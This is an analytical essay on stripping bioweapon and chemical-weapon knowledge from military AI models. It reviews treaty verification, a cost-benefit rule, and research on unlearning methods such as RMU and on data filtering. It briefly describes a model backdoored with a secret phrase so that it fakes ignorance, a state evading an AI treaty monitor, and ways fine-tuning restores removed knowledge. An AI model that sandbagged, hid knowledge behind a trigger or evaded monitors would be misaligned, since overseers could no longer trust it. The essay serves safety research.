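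BWC members exchange only annual declarations about their laboratories, outbreaks and biodefence work. The declarations are politically but not legally binding, and nobody checks them. About 110 of the 186 members sent one in 2024, by the U.S. State Department's count. A member can complain to the Security Council, where Russia, China and the United States can each veto an investigation.

Biological weapons programmes would be hard to inspect even if governments were more willing. A chemical arsenal large enough for a war takes tonnes of ingredients and a plant to process them. But germs multiply, so a biological programme can start from a very small sample, and much of its equipment is similar to that of a vaccine factory. UN inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers than any treaty gives, yet Iraq did not admit that it had made biological weapons until 1995, four years into the inspections.

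Negotiators worked for much of the 1990s on a legally binding agreement to strengthen the BWC, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 members set up a Working Group to try again, with verification as one of its seven topics. The group began drafting in 2025, but procedural deadlock kept it from adopting a final report that year, according to SIPRI.

By the end of its August 2026 session, the BWC Working Group had agreed 93.5% of its draft text, either formally or in informal talks. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that this agreement could still be lost, because the group decides by consensus. One country can block the report, and if the report fails, no state has to honour the paragraphs it accepted. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions, and the United States raised questions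 about the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process risked "imploding".

The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the delegates by video that AI risked dramatically increasing the threat from biological weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat*, 2026). Even if the delegates adopt the report, the BWC will not get inspectors soon. The draft would set up another working group on verification, and in August delegates were still negotiating what that group could discuss. A state deciding in the next few years what its military AI should know therefore has to assume that nobody will be checking its rivals' laboratories.

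Some officials hope AI can do part of the checking. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Such a system might compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and flag discrepancies for people to investigate. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, a paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, calls the idea promising but warns that a cheat could adapt the same algorithms to get around the treaty and the AI that monitors it. For example, a government could run its own version of the system on its records and remove whatever it flagged.

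Using AI for verification would also complicate selective removal. To detect signs of a weapons programme, a model would need some of the knowledge that the proposal takes out. It would belong with the specialist models for defence laboratories, and would give governments another reason to keep such models.

### The case that armies don't want these weapons

All this matters less if armies would have little use for the weapons. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) describes a general view that chemical weapons have little military use and pose too high a risk to civilians. If that view is correct, a state that gives up the knowledge loses an option it would almost never take.

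Gas injured about a million people in the First World War, but it caused only a small share of the war's deaths and never decided the outcome. At the Battle of Loos in 1915, the wind blew some of the British army's gas back over its own trenches. Armies soon issued masks, and from then on gas mainly made fighting slower and more miserable for both sides. In the Second World War, Germany had nerve agents that its enemies lacked, but it did not use them on the battlefield, in part because it feared retaliation.

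Biological weapons are even less convenient for a commander. A disease that breaks out next week doesn't help a general who has to cross a river tomorrow, and an infectious one may spread to the general's own troops and country. President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. Meselson had argued to the government that the United States, with its nuclear weapons, had no need of biological ones and a strong interest in nobody else having them. He was concerned that American research might show poorer countries and terrorists how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. By this reasoning, the United States would lose nothing by forgetting how to make such weapons and would benefit if others forgot too.

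Stigma is another reason for restraint. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that poor performance alone can't explain why states gave up gas, since armies have kept many other cruel or inefficient weapons. In his account, the taboo developed through decades of politics and diplomacy and helped discourage armies from preparing for gas warfare at all. If he is right, states' lack of interest in gas is somewhat more fragile than a purely military explanation suggests, because a taboo can weaken when states break it and go unpunished.

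Chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, as Erath points out. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s. Assad used it against rebel towns in Syria. Most of these victims had no masks and could not retaliate with chemical weapons. Assassins have also found poison useful because they need only a little and want to be able to deny involvement.

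The claim that armies have little interest in chemical weapons is convincing for a large, well-equipped army that expects to fight another one, but much weaker for a regime fighting its own people or a secret service hunting a defector. The evidence is thinner for biological weapons. CBW Events observes that they have not spread in the way many people feared, and attributes this in large part to the BWC. However, the Soviet leadership funded the largest biological weapons programme ever despite having abundant nuclear weapons, and the U.S. State Department believes that Russia's present programme could support a range of military objectives. Better engineering might also reduce the drawbacks that deter generals, and a cautious defence ministry would plan for that possibility.

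### A rule for deciding

The competing considerations fit into one inequality. A state should keep the removal if

S > D + O + T

Here S is the security benefit of a model that can't help an insider, a thief or a misaligned AI to make the weapon. D is the defensive value that the state loses, such as help with vaccines. O is the value of the lost option to build the weapon one day. T is the technical cost, including any damage to the model's other skills. For a banned weapon the option can be broken down further:

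O = p × V

where p is the probability that the state will come to want the weapon while the model is in service, and V is how much the model's help would then be worth.

Suppose a defence ministry removes weapons knowledge from its general model but keeps what medics and planners need. It puts p at 2% and V at 100, so O is 2. These numbers are invented, and their unit is arbitrary. For comparison, the ministry also considers removing cyber knowledge.

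| Input (invented numbers) | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Security benefit, S | 10 | 15 |
| Defensive value lost, D | 3 | 25 |
| Option value lost, O | 2 | 40 |
| Technical cost, T | 2 | 10 |
| Total cost, D + O + T | 7 | 75 |
| Keep the removal? | Yes | No |

In the biology column, the ministry keeps the removal because 10 is more than 7. Then its spies report that a rival is breeding new pathogens, and the ministry raises p from 2% to 6%. This raises the option's value to 6 and the total cost to 11, so the removal is no longer justified. With the other inputs fixed, the decision turns at a p of 5%. A small change in suspicion can therefore reverse it, and suspicion is the input that governments judged so badly in the Soviet and Iraqi cases. Cutting too much from the model could also reverse the decision. If engineers took out all of virology and D rose from 3 to 7, the total cost would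 again be 11.

No such small change would justify removing cyber knowledge. The state uses its hacking capability every day, so the option's value is not discounted for probability. Even with O set to zero, the costs are 35 and the benefit is 15. With O included, the security benefit would have to be more than five times as large, which might be true if a stolen copy of the model could shut down the state's own power grid and banks. The NSA's request that companies hold back cryptography research suggests that officials take such dangers seriously.

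A V of 100 may be much too high for a large state. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that weapons programmes depend heavily on hands-on skill, which scientists build up by working together and can't easily write down. A government that decided to cheat would still have its scientists, archives and laboratories, and could obtain another model, so the missing knowledge would slow it down only a little. A lone insider or a thief has no such team, so a knowledgeable model would help them more. If this is right, the removal hampers the state less than it hampers the people the state is worried about, as the second premise requires. The argument becomes weaker as AI gets better at coaching people through practical work, because the model would then help everybody more.

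V also depends on how else a state could respond to a biological attack. A nuclear power has other ways to retaliate. Egypt has no nuclear weapons and has long tied its refusal to join the CWC to Israel's nuclear arsenal, so its government might value the option more.

### Showing a rival what a model doesn't know

If suspicion changes the answer, two rivals might want to reassure each other by showing that their military models lack biological and chemical weapons knowledge. The simplest test would be to let the other side's experts question the model, but this would prove very little. A model that refuses to answer looks much like one that lacks the knowledge, and a dishonest developer could train the model to give poor answers unless the user enters a secret phrase.

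A better test would resemble the one Roger proposed, in which testers train the model on some of the removed facts and see whether the others come back. The inspectors would need either the weights or supervised use of the host's computers to fine-tune a copy. They would also need to be assured that the copy was the same as the model in service. The host could give them a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and let them compare it with the fingerprints of models on randomly chosen military machines.

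Few armed forces would agree to let inspectors examine their model's weights. The weights would contain anything the model had learned from classified data, along with the cyber capability that the proposal leaves in. A rival who could examine the model might learn which software flaws it can exploit and how to defend against them. The test questions are also sensitive, because they would reveal what each side knows about biological weapons and which knowledge it considers most dangerous. Inspectors could instead ask about harmless facts from nearby fields, but they would then learn less about whether the model still has the dangerous knowledge.

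Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that could check whether a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. The instruments measured the contents but showed the inspector only a green or red light. A computer that both sides had examined beforehand could test a model in the same way, inside a locked room, and report only a pass or a fail. Each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the computer, and building that trust took the nuclear experts years of work on a much simpler device.

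A state could submit one model that lacks the knowledge and keep another that has it. Even a perfect test of the first would not reveal the second. Syria did something similar when it declared part of its chemical arsenal and held back the rest, and a model is much easier to hide than an arsenal. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running it takes more equipment, but a few servers in an ordinary government building would be enough for a small weapons team.

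Inspectors might try to detect the second model while the state was making it. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that specialised AI chips keep records of the models they train, so that inspectors could later check for large training runs that broke an agreement. Inspectors could then catch a state that trained a large model from scratch, but they would probably miss one that downloaded a model with public weights and fine-tuned it on a few chips.

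Rivals therefore probably can't prove to each other that they have given up the knowledge, so each would have to decide without proof. The United States did this in 1969, when Nixon gave up its biological weapons with no means of checking what the Soviet Union was doing. The Soviet Union kept its program, but the United States had judged that it was better off without the weapons either way. A state equally confident in its other forces could remove weapons knowledge from its general models on the same grounds, because doing so would protect it against its own insiders and thieves whatever a rival did. A weaker state that expects a biological attack and has no powerful ally would find that much harder to accept.

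## Unlearning after training

The fourth premise is that engineers can remove banned-weapons knowledge from a model without harming its cyber skills, and the fifth is that the knowledge then stays out. The cheapest way to attempt this is unlearning, which changes an existing model. The best-known unlearning method needs only a few hundred small updates to the weights. If it worked well enough, a developer could turn a commercial model into the proposed military version very cheaply.

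### A test made of stand-ins

To check whether a model has lost a body of knowledge, researchers need questions about it, but a public list of questions about making weapons would help people who want to make them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests nearby knowledge instead. The benchmark (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

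The benchmark's questions cover expert knowledge, such as advanced virology, that a weapon-maker would need along the way or that is closely related to it. They leave out instructions for making a weapon and elementary facts that any student should be able to look up. Li and colleagues expected that a model without this expert knowledge would also lack the more dangerous knowledge. They tested this with 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. One model scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

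Li and colleagues tried to pick mainly offensive material, but 228 of the biology questions are about viral vectors, modified viruses that doctors use in gene therapy. A model that failed the whole biology test would be a poor assistant for a biodefence scientist. This strengthens the case for giving specialists a separate model. Li and colleagues also suggest that approved researchers keep access to the original model.

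The questions test what a model knows, and making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably can't help much, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which still uses the chemistry questions, adds that these questions don't test whether a model would give dangerous help in conversation.

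### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU distorts the activations for hazardous text at an early layer, so that later layers can't process them properly.

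The developer needs forget data, which covers the subject the model should lose, and retain data, which represents everything it should keep. Li and colleagues' forget data for biology was the research papers that the benchmark's questions were based on. For cybersecurity, they used passages about hacking from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Their retain data was Wikipedia articles. They had also collected harmless texts about biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain data was very different from the forget data. Training on similar texts risked teaching the model the removed subject again.

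The training then goes as follows:

1. Make a copy of the model and freeze it, so that its weights never change.
2. Choose one layer, and pick a random direction for its activations. The direction stays the same throughout.
3. Give the model some forget data, and measure how far its activations at that layer are from a distant point in the random direction.
4. Give the model and the frozen copy the same retain data, and measure how far apart their activations are.
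5. Adjust the model's weights to reduce both distances, and repeat with new text.

Li and colleagues adjusted only the chosen layer and the two before it. To remove two subjects, they alternated between biology and cybersecurity texts. In mathematical form, the training reduces a total L, called the loss, which has two parts:

L_forget = average of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget data

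L_retain = average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain data

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

M_updated(t) is the list of activations that the changing model produces for token t at the chosen layer, and M_frozen(t) is the frozen copy's list for the same token. The random direction u is a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1, and c sets how far away the target point is. The double bars with the small 2 mean subtracting one list from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. α sets how much weight training puts on keeping other knowledge intact.

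Suppose each token had only two activations, u was (0.6, 0.8) and c was 10, so the target point was (6, 8). If the original model represents a hazardous token as (1, 2), the forget loss starts at 5² + 6² = 61. The retain loss starts at zero because the model and its copy are still identical. Now suppose an update moves the hazardous token to (5, 7), which cuts the forget loss to 2, but also moves an ordinary token from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), which raises the retain loss to 0.01. With α at 1,200, the value Li and colleagues used for their smallest model, the retain loss adds 12 to the total. The total still falls from 61 to 14, so training favours this update. If the ordinary token had moved to (2.3, 1) instead, the retain loss would have added 108, raising the total to 110, and training would have disfavoured the update.

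The direction can be random because the effect comes mainly from the size of the activations. Li and colleagues found that unusually large activations in the early layers were enough to disrupt processing in the later ones.

### What RMU removed in 2024

Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge together from three open models of the time. They measured the side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from law to virology. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. Guessing would score about 25%.

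| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
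| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The chemistry scores give some support to the fourth premise. Biology is closer to chemistry than to hacking, yet the models kept nearly all their chemistry knowledge when they lost their biology knowledge. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed physics from a model and found only a small change in its mathematics. If unlearning can spare such closely related subjects, removing biology should do little harm to a model's cyber skills.

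Unlearning did much more harm to knowledge that doctors need. The virology questions in MMLU are introductory, yet Yi-34B did no better than chance on them after unlearning. A general military model is supposed to help medics recognise and treat disease, and this one would have lost much of the knowledge it needed to do so. Yi-34B lost 35 points in virology but only two across all subjects, so the damage is hard to see in the overall score. Li and colleagues attribute the imprecision to their retain data, since a model can't learn from Wikipedia articles exactly where hazardous virology ends and ordinary virology begins.

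These results come from small models that are now well out of date. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives newer scores for four open models. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 86.4% in biology and 76.5% in chemistry, so a developer would now have far more knowledge to remove than Li and colleagues did. Two of the four models were built for programming but still scored 78.1% and 83.2% in biology, so a defence ministry can't get the proposed capability profile just by choosing a model that specialises in code.

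### Why the researchers left chemistry in

Li and colleagues wrote the chemistry questions but tried to unlearn only biology and cybersecurity. They were less sure that the safety benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the cost to the model's general abilities. Treaties, however, ban both biological and chemical weapons, so a developer who followed the proposal would have to remove chemistry as well as biology while keeping the cybersecurity knowledge that the researchers removed.

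Chemistry is probably difficult because many of the test questions cover knowledge that has lawful uses. Of the 408 questions, 127 test general knowledge about chemicals and their properties, which factories and hospitals also need. The test also covers explosives, which armies use lawfully every day and the CWC doesn't ban. If a developer trained a military model until it failed the whole chemistry test, army engineers and bomb disposal teams would lose a useful assistant. The developer would need a new test that followed the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon.

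Later researchers have tried removing chemistry knowledge. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that brings scores in all three WMDP subjects close to guessing and keeps more general knowledge than harsher methods do. This makes it more likely that a developer could suppress chemical weapons knowledge. It is still unclear how much other chemistry knowledge the model would lose, because chemistry accounts for only a few of the subjects in MMLU, and a model could lose much of it without its overall score falling far.

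Most of this research also treats cyber knowledge as something to get rid of. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), for instance, judges how much a model has forgotten by combining its biology and cyber scores:

Forget score = √((Bio² + Cyber²) / 2)

Lower scores on this measure are better. A model that scores 25% in both subjects gets 25, while one that scores 25% in biology but keeps Zephyr's original 44% in cybersecurity gets about 36. The model that the proposal calls for would therefore count as a partial failure, so researchers have had little reason to develop methods that remove biology and chemistry knowledge while protecting a model's hacking skills.

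### How much computer science goes with cyber knowledge

The proposal would leave cyber knowledge in the model, so experiments that remove it show what a state would avoid by keeping it. In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a much larger cyber test, UNCD-Cyber, with about 34,000 questions on attackers' techniques and another 2,000 on ordinary computer science, such as how programs organise data. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the questions, and seven doctoral students in computer science checked them. The researchers then tried eight unlearning methods on two models.

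Several of the methods build on gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the forget data. A common refinement adds normal training on retain data to limit the damage. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a related, gentler method that limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent.

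| Method | Cyberattack questions | Ordinary computer science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 62.0 | 57.2 | 62.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.9 | 16.0 | 28.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain data | 16.8 | 30.2 | 59.8 |
| NPO with retain data | 50.1 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
| RMU | 58.7 | 56.6 | 61.1 |

The methods that removed the most cyber knowledge also removed the most computer science knowledge. Across the models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.97, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. That figure exaggerates how closely the subjects are connected, because some methods damaged the model as a whole. Plain gradient ascent cut general knowledge by more than half and left the model barely able to hold a conversation. Gradient ascent with retain data is a fairer test. The model kept nearly all of its general knowledge but lost almost half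 of its computer science knowledge, so the damage was concentrated in the related subject.

*AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results. It tests its own method and ten others on Zephyr-7B, using the WMDP cyber questions and the two computing subjects in MMLU.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 44.0 | 50 | 65 |
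| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 15 | 24 |
| Gradient ascent with retain data | 29.9 | 49 | 37 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 49 | 45 |
| AGTAO | 25.3 | 51 | 68 |

AGTAO adjusts the training when forgetting one text would push the weights in the opposite direction from remembering another. It also trains the model to forget while a simulated attacker disturbs its activations. The model's cyber score fell to the level of guessing, while its computer science and computer security scores rose slightly. The rise means little because each subject has only 100 questions. But the model apparently lost nothing in either subject, whereas RMU lowered its computer security score by 20 points.

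The two experiments are hard to reconcile. UNCD-Cyber covers far more of computer science than the 100 exam questions, so it could detect losses they would miss. AGTAO is also newer, so Lang and colleagues couldn't have tested it. Other recent work suggests uneven progress. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the best new method scored 0.674 on a combined measure of forgetting and general knowledge, compared with 0.677 for RMU, which was then almost two years old.

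None of these tests measures whether a model can write a long program or find a flaw in a real system, which are the skills a military would want. Those skills may decline too. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. If so, removing a model's hacking knowledge could make the software it writes for its own side less secure. On this evidence, a state has good technical as well as military reasons to object to removing cyber knowledge, and the proposal is right to treat that removal as the larger concession.

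### Problems with the questions

Some WMDP questions don't test anything dangerous. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025), people read a sample of 128 cyber questions and judged 20 harmless. One is about which command changes a file's permissions, which anyone who administers a computer needs to know. If the sample is typical, about 300 of the 1,987 cyber questions are like this.

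A perfect unlearning method would therefore not push the cyber score all the way down to 25%. Easley and Farquhar estimated where it should stop for a Google model that originally scored 58%. If the model guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and did as well as before on the 20 harmless ones, it would score

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30

If the model knew all 20 harmless answers, it would score about 37%. The paper's method lowered the model's score to 37%, with almost no loss on harmless computing questions. By this estimate, a model that scores 25% has probably lost some knowledge it should have kept, although most papers would count the lower score as better.

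Good guessing causes the opposite error, making models seem to have recovered more knowledge than they have. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 21 cyber questions that models answered correctly again after an attempt to recover the lost knowledge. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. Some of the recovered score may therefore come from models choosing the longest answer, though the sample is too small to estimate how much.

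A low overall score can also hide knowledge that remains. Lang and colleagues sorted their questions by type of attack technique. The version of Llama-3-8B that scored only 16.8% overall was still proficient in one type, collecting data from a system that an attacker has already entered. Similarly, a model might forget most biological agents and still know a good deal about one. Testing each subtopic separately would reveal this. Lang and colleagues used their results for each type to choose where to unlearn further, which slightly weakened the models' other abilities.

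WMDP's forget and retain texts also differ in many ways besides how dangerous they are. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that most methods other than RMU struggled with this data, especially in biology, and suggests that the models were responding to those other differences. For example, a model might learn to do badly on anything that reads like a research paper but still answer a dangerous question asked in plain language. The researchers addressed this by having another model rewrite both sets of texts as questions and answers.

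A low test score does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge being tested. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects a model's activations while it is answering and leaves its weights unchanged. This lowered Zephyr's cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5% and its general knowledge score by less than one point, results as good as those of most unlearning methods. The model still held all its cyber knowledge, because its weights had not changed. A defence ministry that tested it only with multiple-choice questions could not have told whether the knowledge had been removed or only suppressed.

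### Whether the knowledge stays out

Besides scoring the unlearned models, Li and colleagues trained simple detectors to read the correct answers from the models' activations, but the detectors did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for wording that would make Yi-34B answer a dangerous question. The search succeeded quickly with the original model but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after more than seven hours. They ran the search on just one question from each subject, so this is only weak evidence that RMU can resist a user who can only enter prompts.

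When Li and colleagues trained an unlearned model on more cybersecurity text, its cyber score recovered. They did not consider this a failure, because they had in mind a company that keeps its weights to itself and can unlearn just before it releases a model to customers. The proposal's customer, however, may hold the weights and fine-tune the model itself.

The knowledge can return even if nobody tries to restore it. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have seen removed knowledge reappear after fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless, unrelated data. An army that fine-tuned its model on supply records could in principle undo part of the removal without noticing. Some methods are designed to resist this, but Barez and colleagues say they have major drawbacks in efficiency, stability and performance on ordinary tasks.

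RMU's design helps explain why the knowledge comes back so easily. It changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. Barez and colleagues cite later work that found much of RMU's effect comes from noise the model adds to its own activations when it detects a hazardous subject. In the reading club's case, the chatbot would still have the murderer's identity stored, but would produce nonsense whenever someone mentioned the novel. Easley and Farquhar say their own method may also have made the dangerous knowledge impossible to express without fully removing it, and that it doesn't stop someone who can fine-tune the model.

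*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to the middle of 2026, reaches the same conclusion about the field. It reserves the term "true forgetting" for a model that behaves as if it had been trained from scratch without the data, and none of the methods it reviews achieves this. Most only stop a model from giving the answers under normal questioning, and they resist someone with full access to the weights little better than refusal training does. The survey also finds that current tests, including WMDP, can't certify that a model has lost the knowledge.

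Shankar and colleagues consider true forgetting the minimum useful defence for hazardous knowledge, but that is too strict for some military purposes. An officer who can only type questions into a general model would get less help from incoherent answers about nerve agents than from clear ones, even if the knowledge remained in the model's weights. But the proposal relied on removal because a state can switch off a classifier and train away refusals. If a state can also train away unlearning, perhaps by accident, unlearning loses most of its advantage over the safeguards it was meant to replace.

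A developer could retest the model after each round of fine-tuning and repeat the unlearning if necessary. Roger's retraining test would be more informative than multiple-choice questions. However, Barez and colleagues warn that repeated unlearning can gradually degrade a model, because each round starts from one that is already slightly damaged. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) report better results with a method that targets only the most informative words in each forget text, such as names and technical terms, and their models remained stable over many rounds. But they tested it on facts about people, news articles and books, which are much easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge than virology is from medicine.

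## Models that never learn the subject

With data filtering, the model has nothing to unlearn because the developer leaves the documents out of the training data. In the reading club's case, a model that never saw the ending could not recover it through further training on other books.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The team, mostly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, but the team removed the hazardous documents from some models' training data. Any difference in the models' knowledge therefore had to come from the filtering.

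### A word list and a classifier

The team wanted to keep the models from learning the biology that the WMDP benchmark tests. It started with Li and colleagues' forget data, a set of 24,453 research papers, and used a language model to extract scientific terms from 15,231 of them. It then removed terms that occur mostly in general biology papers, which left 6,178.

The filter then searched about 410 million web documents for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them went straight into the training data. The strong version of the filter discarded the rest, 8.42% of the total.

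A word list can't distinguish a dangerous paper from a newspaper article that uses the same words. This one includes "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies", which any doctor might write about. In one check, it caught 98% of the documents it was supposed to catch, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. For a less strict version of the filter, the team added a classifier, a small language model that reads each flagged document and decides whether to discard it. The classifier was trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, and the examples to keep included Li and colleagues' passages on hacking. A developer who copied this method would therefore be training the filter to keep cyber knowledge, as the proposal requires.

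Even with the classifier, filtering took only 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The percentage should be smaller for a large commercial model, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training also grows with the number of weights.

### What the filtered models knew

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text with more science. The strong filter used only the word list in both stages. The weak filter added the classifier in the second stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter.

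Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores about 25% on both tests. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
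|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biology, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU exam | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Predicting a passage's last word | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

When the models rated each answer separately, the strong filter reduced their scores to the level of guessing. General ability hardly changed, and some scores rose. But the team stopped training the unfiltered model once it could answer about half of the full set of biology questions, so it was weak to begin with and knew far less than the best open models do now.

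The study also leaves the weakest part of the second premise untested. The researchers used high-school and college exam questions to check whether the models kept harmless biology, but they left out virology because it overlaps too much with what they were removing. We therefore don't know how much less useful the models would be to a military medic, though the terms on the word list suggest the loss could be large.

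### Anthropic's filter for four kinds of weapon

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. The filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is closer to the proposal than O'Brien and colleagues' filter because it includes chemistry, but it would also remove knowledge of nuclear weapons, which the United States lawfully has.

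They compared six ways of detecting harmful documents. The most accurate used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, with a set of written rules, but running it on the whole training set would have cost too much. They instead chose a much smaller model fine-tuned for the job, and trained new language models on the documents it did not filter out.

At the setting they chose, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the share of the model's knowledge that disappeared was

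(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 1/3

By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed half on their multiple-choice test, though the two studies used different questions.

Anthropic's experiment is useful mainly for what it shows about side effects. The model showed no significant loss in harmless chemistry and biology, general knowledge or computer code. The code result is the closest either study comes to evidence that filtering preserves cyber skills, but it is limited because Chen and colleagues measured only how well the model predicts code, not whether it can find flaws in it. The filter also left two thirds of the dangerous knowledge in place, and a weaker filter is less likely to damage other abilities.

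*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering one domain can have substantial unintended effects on another. There is no strong reason to expect this for biology and hacking, apart from some shared vocabulary. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that only context shows whether "virus" belongs to virology or computer security. A filter based on a crude word list could therefore remove security manuals.

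### Ordinary fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to undo their own safeguard by training the filtered models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. For comparison, they did the same to models protected by circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles how a finished model processes hazardous text. The circuit-breaking models soon scored as well as the unfiltered one. The filtered models also improved but still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one, according to EleutherAI's blog post about the study, *Deep Ignorance*.

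An army has little reason to do this to its own general model. It is more likely to bring the knowledge back by accident, as Barez and colleagues warn, so the study also repeated the fine-tuning with the same settings on unrelated Wikipedia articles instead of the hazardous papers. The filtered models' biology scores did not improve. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the models learned nothing about dangerous biology from the articles.

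The likely reason is that circuit breaking, like RMU, only obscures the knowledge, whereas a filtered model has no hidden knowledge to release.

A smaller experiment supports this. To check whether the filtered model was failing only because it was unused to exams, the team fine-tuned it on nearly 99,000 practice documents screened with the word list. The filtered and unfiltered models' biology scores both rose by about two points, leaving the filtered model about ten points behind.

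This is the best evidence so far for the fifth premise. If a state fine-tuned a filtered model on malicious software and records of past intrusions, the model would probably still lack knowledge of biological weapons, since such material contains even less biology than Wikipedia. But O'Brien and colleagues did not test fine-tuning for cyber work. A state might also train its model much longer than they did, and by trial and error on hacking tasks as well as on text.

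An army's own files may be riskier training data than Wikipedia because they could include manuals on chemical defence, medical reports and intelligence on foreign weapons programmes. If an army fine-tuned a model on a billion tokens and 1% of them concerned the removed subject, the model would train on 10 million tokens about it, or about 3% of what O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore the knowledge. The army could avoid most of this by first filtering its files with the developer's word list, which would take ordinary computers and little money.

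### How much retraining it takes

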